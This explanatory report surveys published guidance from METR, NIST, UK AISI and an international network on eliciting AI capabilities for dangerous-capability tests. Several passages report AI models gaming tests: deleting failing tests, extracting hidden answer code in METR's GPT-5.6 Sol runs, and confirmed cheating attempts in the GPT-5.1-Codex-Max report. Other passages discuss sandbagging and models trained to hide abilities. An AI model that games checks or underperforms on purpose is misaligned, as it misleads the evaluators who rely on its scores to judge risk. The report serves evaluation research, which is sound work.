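# Published guidelines for eliciting AI capabilities: what METR, NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network ask of evaluators

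## What capability elicitation is and who has written guidance on it

Capability elicitation is the work an evaluator does on a trained AI model, such as rewriting the prompt, adding tools or training the model further, so that a test shows what the model can do. A model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test. Developers and governments use these scores to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and too little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Since March 2024, four bodies have published guidance on how to elicit capabilities thoroughly: METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI); the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the International Network, to which the UK and US governments belong.

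### One task and many scores

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a program that finds the quickest journey through a railway timetable. Hidden tests decide whether the program works. In the simplest version, the model receives a description of the task and writes the program straight out, without being able to run it. It fails, say, because its program mishandles trains that arrive after midnight.

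The evaluator might first change the prompt, the text the model receives. It takes very little effort to ask the model to work through the problem before it writes any code, or to show it a few solved problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on improvements of this kind. In one of them, step-by-step prompting raised a Google model's school mathematics scores more than switching to a model almost nine times its size.

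Tools can also improve a model's performance. A model that can run Python code can test its timetable program on a few journeys and notice the wrong arrival times. How much tools help depends on the task. One small model in the same collection, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools, beat a model with about twenty times its training compute (the amount of computation used in training) on mathematics and factual questions. It was barely better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

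A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and act in a loop as an agent. For the timetable problem, a scaffold might run each version of the program, pass the error messages back to the model, store notes on what has already failed and ask for another version. A 2023 scaffold called LATS worked in roughly this way, searching through a branching tree of partial solutions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored the stronger GPT-4 with only a basic prompt and solved examples on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used about eighty times as much computation as a single direct answer.

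Repeated attempts can also change the score. If a model has a one in twenty chance of writing a correct program, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one correct program about 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). The higher figure is useful only to someone who can identify the correct program. An evaluator therefore has to say whether a pass means the first attempt worked or any attempt did.

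The most invasive step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further to change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The evaluator could train the model on thousands of solved routing problems. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had models invent programming puzzles, then fine-tuned them on the solutions that ran correctly. Fine-tuning the smallest model improved performance more than switching to a model with 22 times its training compute, and it took about 0.04% of the compute used in the original training.

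The model in the timetable example does not change until the evaluator fine-tunes it, so its failure on the bare question and its pass inside the scaffold are both accurate results for the same weights.

### The elicitation gap, and errors in both directions

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as an attempt to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. NIST calls much the same thing performance optimisation, and Davidson and colleagues call it post-training enhancements, meaning any improvement after the main training run, from a better prompt to fine-tuning.

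The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test recorded and the performance that more or better elicitation would have shown. If the timetable model passes 5% of the time with a bare prompt and would pass 60% of the time in a good scaffold, an evaluator who stops at the bare prompt leaves a gap of 55 percentage points. This evaluator sees only the 5% and doesn't know how large the gap is. Somebody who tries harder may discover it months later, and that person may have bad intentions.

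Such a gap makes a score an underestimate, but scores can also be overestimates, sometimes because of elicitation itself. If an evaluator sees the timetable program fail and adds "remember the trains after midnight" to the prompt, the score on this problem will improve, but the evaluator will learn very little about how the model would do on the next one. The answers may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may find a loophole, such as deleting the tests that its program fails. METR acknowledges that its own method, which lets evaluators correct certain failures during a test, can make a score too high if they wrongly excuse a failure that reflects a real limitation.

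These differences can affect safety decisions because developers often tie their precautions to thresholds. Davidson and colleagues cite a rule that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted in 2023. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold for concern if it passed at least half of the tasks. Under that rule, a better prompt that raised a model's success rate on every task from 5% to 12.5% would take it from passing none of the tasks to passing all of them. The developer would then have to strengthen its protections, even though the model's weights had not changed.

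Anthropic deliberately set the bar that low as a safety buffer against improvements that outsiders might make later. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning they surveyed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so people who could never train a frontier model can still raise the performance of one they have access to. A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities and publishes its weights cannot take them back. A developer that overestimates them may restrict or withhold a useful model over a danger that does not exist, but it can reverse that decision after a better test.

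### The estimate of five to twenty times

UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". The figures go back to a survey by Davidson and colleagues. Because ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz, they expressed improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they take a model trained with compute *C* and add an enhancement that raises its score from *p* to *p\**. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach *p\**. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

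The Google models from the prompting example show how this works. One had 62 billion parameters (weights) and the other had 540 billion. Both trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed by the same factor as their size, 540/62, or roughly nine. Step-by-step prompting helped the smaller model more than the extra size would have, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying its training compute by about nine.

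Davidson and colleagues took scores from other people's papers rather than running experiments, so they could often establish only a lower bound on the gain from an enhancement. If a small model with the enhancement beat a large one without it, the gain had to exceed the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. They examined fourteen enhancements in detail. Most of those they could measure gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many gave more than twentyfold. "Between five and twenty" is therefore a loose paraphrase of the result, which has no upper limit of twenty.

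Davidson and colleagues also give several good reasons to think that some of the estimates are too high. The 540-billion-parameter model had too little training for its size, which made the prompting technique look more effective in the comparison. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with data from newer models, they found smaller gains. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does best. A large gain may also mean only that extra training compute does little to improve results on that particular test. The individual figures also can't be multiplied together to get a combined gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when an evaluator uses several enhancements on one task, though they had too little data to measure them.

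The method suits scaffolds least. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run an experiment, so on many agent tasks there is no unassisted score to compare with, and the survey gives no estimate for several of the scaffolds it describes.

The survey dates from December 2023 and covers models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Some of what counted as an enhancement then, such as the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, is an ordinary setting today. The survey is still evidence that gaps in those years could be large and cheap to close, but it does not justify multiplying a 2026 model's score by five or by twenty.

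### The four bodies and their documents

METR tests frontier models, the most capable ones, mainly for dangerous autonomous abilities. UK AISI is part of the British government and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, works on capability elicitation through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

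The fourth body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with a *Mission statement* (2024). Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

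Their main documents on elicitation, in order of publication, are these:

- 15 March 2024: METR (2024) published guidelines for capability elicitation. They are for developers and evaluators who test models for dangerous autonomous abilities, though much of the method carries over to other risks. METR released an example of a complete evaluation protocol alongside them.
- July 2024: The first public draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known by its number, AI 800-1, is for developers of general-purpose models that people could turn to harmful ends.
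- 15 January 2025: NIST issued a second draft of AI 800-1, which it announced as *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Developers remain the main audience. The draft adds an appendix on model evaluations and others on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.
- 2025: UK AISI published its structured protocol, a checklist that its own researchers use for elicitation experiments across cyber, autonomy and criminal misuse, and that it offers to other evaluators.
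- 30 January 2026: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the first draft of a separate document, AI 800-2, to public comment. It is for technical staff at any organisation that runs automatically scored tests on language models or agents.
- July 2026: The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests. Tests of agents are outside its scope, although the Network thinks many of its practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance with particular attention to agents.

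All of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it is provisional. METR published its resources as version 0.1, a "beta", before it had carried out a full evaluation by its own method. The three NIST texts are public drafts. In July 2026 the Network was still working from the January draft of AI 800-2. UK AISI uses its checklist in its own work but regards the norms for the more intuitive parts of elicitation as still evolving.

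The four sets of guidance are connected. CAISI and UK AISI both belong to the Network, whose document builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for detail. METR suggested fuller guidance on elicitation in its September 2024 response to the first draft of AI 800-1. Some of the agreement among the four comes from shared authorship, so it should count for less than the same view from four groups working separately.

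The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, and calls its centre CAISSI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November that the centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model compared with, say, an internet search. The US government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the government had not released the text by September, so outside evaluators could not compare the framework's demands with the published guidance.

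## METR's case for estimating what a model could do after plausible improvement

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR considers what people other than a model's developer could get the model to do. Its example protocol describes someone who steals a model's weights, then prompts or fine-tunes the model to carry out a harmful task from start to finish. In that case, the performance the thief could reach matters more than the score the developer's testers recorded.

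METR describes the guidelines as priorities for approximating an agent's "full potential capability". Under the protocol, an evaluator has not finished if another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance. The score should therefore represent what people could reach with plausible further work. This standard is more workable than "full potential capability" taken literally, which would give an evaluator no stopping point because somebody may always find a better prompt later.

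METR also had reason to distrust the scores of models tested without further work. Developers usually fine-tuned their models to be helpful assistants, not to work alone for long periods, so these models would do very badly on METR's tasks. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by making no effort to improve the model's performance, even without knowing the tasks. METR therefore thought verifying this effort was more important than keeping the tasks secret. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report. The weakest option was for the developer to state publicly that it had done its best, in the hope that whistleblowers would speak up if it hadn't.

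### From elicitation to a score

The evaluator first improves the agent on a tuning set, a group of tasks used only for that purpose. METR expects this to involve repeated rounds of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. The agent then attempts a separate evaluation set, and only those attempts count towards the score. Each attempt has a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may process and produce. METR set the budget so that the compute would cost at least twice as much as paying a person to do the task. METR conceded that a model that succeeded at twenty times the human cost could still be worrying, but the agents of 2024 rarely made good use of much larger budgets.

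Evaluators then read the transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, for every attempt that fell short of full marks. Some of these will be spurious failures, caused by the test set-up or an easily fixed fault rather than a lack of capability. For example, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the scaffold may have crashed. METR's guidelines have evaluators correct easily fixed failures during the test itself, so that they are less likely to miss important capabilities that others, such as someone who stole the model, could attain by fixing the same faults.

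The protocol turns the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can manage, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR sorts tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. The lowest holds tasks of one to four minutes and the highest, tasks of 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get *L*. The horizon in hours is then 4^*L*/60. In one of METR's illustrations, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the top two. Its *L* is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. Because *L* is an exponent, adding 0.5 to it doubles the horizon, so decisions about which failures to excuse can noticeably change the result.

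METR tentatively suggested that a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%) was unlikely for a model with a horizon below one hour, even if the developer released it or trained a successor with up to four times the effective compute.

### A month's work and its errors

METR hoped that a small team could manage this level of elicitation within a month, once it had its equipment set up and some experience of such evaluations. It thought a developer could reasonably pause training or a release for that long. METR also aimed to keep a whole evaluation under $2 million. At that price, ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers.

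If a developer's team cannot find large improvements in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will find them without a large effort. METR cautions against relying on this evidence too heavily, because the team may have missed a simple trick by bad luck, and general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy.

The first fault METR lists in the method is that reading and correcting failures takes a lot of labour. The method can also underestimate a model when a fixable limitation does not show up as a distinct failure. For example, if a model reasoned a little less carefully than it could on every task, reviewers would see ordinary mistakes in its transcripts and find nothing in particular to correct. Reviewers can also overestimate a model by excusing real failures.

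Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of 200 attempts, for an uncorrected score of 40%. Reviewers read the transcripts of the 120 failures and judge 30 of them spurious. Some are easy to settle, such as a correct answer that the scoring program rejected because of a stray space. In others, the connection dropped halfway through, and nobody knows how the attempt would have ended. If all 30 would have succeeded, the score is 110 out of 200, or 55%, so the corrected score lies between 40% and 55%. If only 20 would have succeeded, it is 50%.

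That range reflects only the uncertainty about those 30 attempts. If a better prompt would also have turned 30 of the 90 seemingly genuine failures into successes, the model could reach 70%. Reviewers might not discover this however often they reread the transcripts. At twenty minutes a transcript, they would already have spent 40 hours on the 120 failures.

### The 2024 study and the safety margin

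Correction deals only with faults that somebody notices, so METR wanted developers to add a safety margin for later improvements. Under the protocol, a developer raises the measured score before comparing it with a danger threshold. The size of the increase depends on the decision the developer is making. A developer about to publish a model's weights, for example, must allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do.

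In a companion study, METR (2024) tried to measure how large such improvements might be. It built ten agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The most elaborate added tools for editing files, browsing the web and handling images. At every step, it also generated eight possible actions and chose the one rated highest by a separate model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human judgements of agents' actions.

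The agents attempted 195 moderately easy tasks, which ranged from repairing a web server to answering difficult science questions with a browser. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing the agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had levelled off.

| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model before OpenAI's post-training, simplest scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
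| June 2023 release, simplest scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release, METR's most elaborate scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training therefore produced a large gain, about the same as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's additional work added eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should not test a model for dangerous autonomy until someone has fine-tuned it to follow instructions and act as a basic agent. It concluded more tentatively that dramatic gains are hard to find after competent fine-tuning of that kind. Lowering performance was easier, as two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

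Some features of the study probably exaggerated the differences between agents. METR chose the tasks partly to suit the agents' level, and for some groups of tasks it ran a trial agent first and kept the group only if that agent had some success. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, and that model could probably have done better than 5%.

Larger gains may have been possible for other reasons too. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's commercial service, without access to the weights, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not particularly dangerous. OpenAI had probably already optimised its models for ordinary coding and question-answering, so there might be more room for easy improvement on tasks closer to real threats. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

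The study provides little basis for setting a safety margin. Its results are in percentage points on fairly easy tasks, whereas the protocol expresses danger in hours of human work. METR proposed similar experiments to learn how the time horizon grows with elicitation effort, but it did not give developers a figure to use as a margin.

### METR's practice since 2025

METR still measures time horizons but now calculates them differently. It fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR last updated in May 2026, describes the procedure. Staff choose a scaffold and fix the causes of spurious failures on a small tuning set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger evaluation set. METR therefore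 makes most corrections before the scored runs, although it may still repair a broken task and restart the runs. The paper's description of the tuning stage does not mention fine-tuning, which the 2024 protocol expected.

After the runs, software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR also checks whether the token budget was large enough. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

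METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Neither scaffold is specialised for a particular company's models, which led some readers to suspect that METR was underestimating the models' capabilities. Anthropic has optimised its Claude Code scaffold for its own models, and OpenAI has done the same with Codex.

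In February 2026, METR (2026) tested that suspicion on two models. It resampled its results many times and counted how often the specialised scaffold did better. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A METR researcher also read transcripts of tasks where the specialised scaffolds had done much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The results include corrected scores for those attempts.

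The token budget might also have limited the specialised scaffolds' results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Because Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR's versions of the two products were also "still rough around the edges", and a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. A version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better too, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. The products' results may have been unremarkable partly because programmers normally use them interactively, while the agent works alone on METR's tasks.

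When METR (2026) moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to their scaffold and prompts. On a newer, larger set of tasks, however, o3's time horizons in the two systems were nearly identical, at 116 and 119 minutes.

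### How much the judgement calls matter

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how these decisions can affect one model's result. The main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR gave each attempt 32 million tokens, its largest budget up to then, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest.

Reviewers read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model. Some of the failures seemed spurious, because the task was ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the time horizon estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure", since the reviewers had looked only at failures and would have missed faulty tasks that made success too easy. Removing the tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion,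 about 28%, so it hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

Checking for reward hacking, by contrast, lowered the estimate by about an hour. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating, which METR counted as failures. If METR had counted those 14 as successes and also removed the seven tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the main estimate. METR judged that even this would not have changed its conclusion that the risk was low.

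METR was less sure that it could rule out sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Reviewers and a monitor found no sign of it in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but METR described this evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements independently.

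In the report, METR estimated future improvement by extrapolating from several years of growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days earlier, and projected a near-worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. This projection partly serves the purpose of the 2024 safety margin and gives a specific number. But it covers the progress of OpenAI's models in general, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how much more capability an attacker could get from existing weights. METR also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend.

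### Stronger models and less conclusive tests

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but could not establish one. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure.

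Reward hacking has also become a bigger problem for the measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR also thought that the scaffold's prompts could affect how often a model cheats, so a change meant to improve elicitation might alter the cheating rate.

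METR's recent pre-release evaluations have drawn on a broader mix of evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR (2026) had the same access time for Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Ten business days is about half the month that METR had allowed for elicitation in 2024, although its staff now have far more experience and better tools. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on one test, a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic had told it.

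Information from inside a company can reveal elicitation techniques and uses of a model that an outside tester would miss, but it is harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than the pre-release evaluations, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

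## The UK AI Security Institute's case for running elicitation as a controlled experiment

METR's 2024 protocol had evaluators keep improving an agent until another team could not quickly do better. But a team that has changed the prompt, tools and scaffold may not know which change helped, or whether any would help on new tasks. In July 2025, UK AISI published a protocol for finding this out, in which researchers run each attempted improvement as an experiment, with a baseline for comparison and separate tasks for the final measurement.

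The institute wanted elicitation run as a controlled experiment because methods were inconsistent and often transferred poorly between models and tasks, which made it hard for researchers to build on one another's results. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how colleagues ran these experiments. In the same month, the institute criticised tests for scheming, in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotal evidence and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

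### From question sets to a checklist

The institute had been working towards this position for over a year. In its first technical results, published in May 2024, a "scaffold" meant a set of external tools such as a Python interpreter, and models had one only for some tasks. That September, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* described a more careful procedure, in which models answered hundreds of open-ended questions and another model graded the answers against expert guidance.

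The institute's researchers divided the questions into three sets. They used the first for worked examples in the prompt and the second to compare elicitation techniques, and kept the third for the final score. They pointed out that anyone can get 100% by putting the answer in the prompt, but that this doesn't show how the model handles unseen questions. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, they also generated about five answers to each question and averaged the grades.

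Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that they had to tune each model separately. Some models benefited from worked examples, while others were sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Tuning takes time, so they spent more of it on unfamiliar model families, new techniques and models whose early results looked unusually strong. This makes sense for finding dangerous capabilities, but it makes models harder to compare, because less tuning may lower a model's score.

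In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three levels of effort. Automated tests would take a few days and give little confidence that they had measured a model's best performance. Concerning results would lead to one or two weeks of work that included elicitation designed for that model, and then, if necessary, to several weeks of testing by experts. The institute also preregistered its evaluations by settling the methods, the scoring and the general form of the claims before it received the model. This included the elicitation procedure but not the final prompts and settings, which researchers can find only by working with the model.

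### What the checklist covers

The 2025 checklist has researchers establish a baseline (the model's performance without the change under test), choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. The baseline is only useful if the evaluator has taken similar care over both versions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a comparison with uneven preparation. Its main agents had gone through several rounds of scaffold improvements. As a check, the researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but acknowledged that they had spent less time on that set-up. If an agent does worse under those conditions, evaluators can't tell whether the scaffold or the shorter preparation is the cause.

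The type of analysis depends on the question. An evaluator testing whether a scaffold's note-taking feature helps has to keep everything else the same. Changing everything at once is fine for finding out how high a score the model can reach, but it won't show which change mattered. Choosing the analysis in advance removes the temptation to search the results for whichever comparison came out best. A pilot study, or small trial run, can expose faults in the set-up and show how much the results vary before the evaluator pays for the full experiment.

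The checklist also covers data leakage and distribution shift, two standard problems in machine learning. Data leakage occurs when information about the test tasks gets into the tuning process, for example when an evaluator reads the test questions while writing the prompt. Distribution shift occurs when the tuning tasks differ in kind from the test tasks. For example, a prompt tuned on website attacks may not improve results on codebreaking problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a small exploratory set alongside the tuning and evaluation sets, so that evaluators can experiment by hand on a few items.

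Finally, researchers report their results in a consistent format and include the techniques that failed. The institute says it does this to avoid duplicated effort and to improve its shared methods. Recording failures also helps colleagues judge whether a success was due to luck. If researchers try twenty useless prompts, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the records contain only that success, colleagues will adopt a useless prompt.

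### How the techniques raise a score

UK AISI lists five kinds of technique. The simplest are prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or break a task into parts. An agent looking for a weakness in a server might otherwise keep trying small variations of its first attack. With a plan, it can check the programs running on the server one at a time.

The protocol also lists tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access, which let a model check its work. On the institute's cyber tests, scaffolds that gave models better access to tools consistently improved performance, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

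Evaluators can also have the model generate several answers and then choose the best one. As with the repeated attempts at the timetable problem, this helps only if someone can recognise a correct answer, so the score can depend as much on the method of choosing as on the model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warned that evaluators who report the best of several answers must make sure that the chosen answers are better and do not merely suit the quirks of the grading model.

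An agent scaffold gives the model repeated chances to correct an early mistake. In a multi-agent set-up, several copies of the model criticise one another's work or debate the answer. A copy that did not write a faulty program may find the fault more easily than the copy that did, although all of them may miss the same faults. Several copies also use more compute than one, and the institute found in later studies that extra compute alone can raise an agent's score, so a fair baseline would give a single agent the same total compute.

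The list is not exhaustive. *Early lessons* also included fine-tuning, adjusting settings such as temperature, and getting around a model's safeguards.

Before refining any of these techniques, an evaluator should look for what the checklist calls egregious failures, such as an agent refusing the task or being unable to operate its tools. As the AI Security Institute pointed out in its later work on transcripts, a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. To check for such failures in question sets, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen calculated the share of correct answers among all the questions and again among only those the model had tried to answer. If the figures are 40% and 80%, the model left half of the questions unanswered, and the evaluator should find out why before concluding that it doesn't know the answers. To deal with refusals, the institute has asked developers for versions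 of their models without the usual safeguards.

Under the checklist, researchers should also exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting. Nobody can try every prompt, so in practice this has to mean working through the known techniques. Even then, prompting may not be enough. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide their abilities. Prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it in one kind of model.

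### A small experiment from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a planning prompt makes a model better at capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find text hidden in a computer system. The prompt tells the agent to list possible ways in, rank them and record what it has tried. The evaluator has 140 challenges and randomly assigns 4 to exploration, 96 to tuning and 40 to the final evaluation.

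The evaluator starts with the model in a simple loop with a command line and a fixed token budget. This agent succeeds in 14% of its attempts at the tuning challenges. Transcripts from the exploratory challenges show a gross failure in the command-line tool, which cuts off long outputs, sometimes just before the hidden text. Repairing the tool raises the success rate to 25%. The evaluator uses the repaired agent as the baseline because the fault had nothing to do with planning.

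The evaluator then runs a pilot on 20 of the tuning challenges, with five attempts at each by the baseline agent and five by an agent with a draft of the planning prompt. The per-challenge differences in success rate between the two agents have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 40 challenges in the final evaluation, the standard error of the average difference will be about 4 points (25/√40), so a 95% confidence interval will extend roughly 8 points either way. The experiment would usually detect a gain of ten points but probably miss a gain of three. The evaluator decides this is good enough and writes down the planned analysis, which is the average difference in success rate with the same token budget for both agents.

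The evaluator then tries six versions of the prompt on the tuning challenges, chooses the best and makes no further changes. Both agents attempt each of the 40 final challenges five times, which gives 200 attempts per agent.

| Stage | Baseline agent | Agent with planning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning challenges, before the repair | 14% | not run |
| Tuning challenges, after the repair | 25% | 41% (best of six versions) |
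| Final challenges | 26% | 37% |

The result is a gain of 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 19. The evaluator reports it with the token budget, the repair and the scores of the five rejected prompts. Someone less careful might have credited the planning prompt with the full 27-point difference between the first score, 14%, and the best, 41%. The repair accounted for 11 of those points, and another 5 disappeared on new challenges, probably because the evaluator had chosen the prompt that best suited the tuning challenges.

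If the evaluator changes the scaffold because of the 37% score and measures the change on the same 40 challenges, those challenges become part of the tuning set. The evaluator needs to either use new challenges or leave the final set alone until all the tuning is finished.

### The part that remains a craft

The evaluator's idea of trying a planning prompt would come from reading transcripts, knowing how people break into computer systems and having worked with similar models, not from the experiment itself. This is why UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It treats the more intuitive and creative parts of the checklist as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate the work.

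The institute divided its staff in the same way. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* described the Science of Evaluations team as an independent voice on the quality of measurements, including the institute's own. A separate team, Capabilities Post-Training, tried to get the best possible performance from models. It experimented with automated prompt-writing, specialised tools for analysing software and different agent designs, and it fine-tuned both open and proprietary models. At the time, the institute's agent had the best result on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

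The best argument for the protocol is that skilled people can easily fool themselves. An evaluator who has spent a week on a prompt will tend to believe that it works, and a colleague who inherits the prompt will have no way to check. The experiment in the example would have taken a few hundred extra attempts and removed more than half of the apparent gain. New staff can use records of many such experiments to learn which techniques to try first.

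Controlled experiments are much less useful for finding a model's upper limit. They can show that a technique helped, but a run of failures may only mean that the researchers had poor ideas. Controls also take time and compute. In the example, half of the final attempts went to an agent that the evaluator already expected to be worse. During a short testing period before a model's release, a team might learn more by trying another scaffold. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published five months after the protocol, the institute acknowledged that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities.

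### Different attackers and later models

UK AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different threat actors could do with the same model. These actors may differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their subject knowledge and their compute budget. Someone who knows little about computer security can type a question into a chatbot but may not notice that the answer is wrong. A criminal group with a good programmer could build a scaffold, and a well-funded organisation could run many agents together. An evaluator can test the model with the techniques available to each actor and report separate success rates.

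In 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen regarded this as the ideal but did not do it. They carried out elicitation once, using every technique they thought likely to help, and described the resulting estimate of the upper bound as a compromise. *Early lessons* suggested representing inexperienced users more realistically by taking prompts from recordings of their conversations with AI systems. By 2025, the institute was also using teams of cyber and AI specialists to find the least human help an agent needed to complete a task. It was considering ways to estimate the expertise and resources that various actors would need to match its results.

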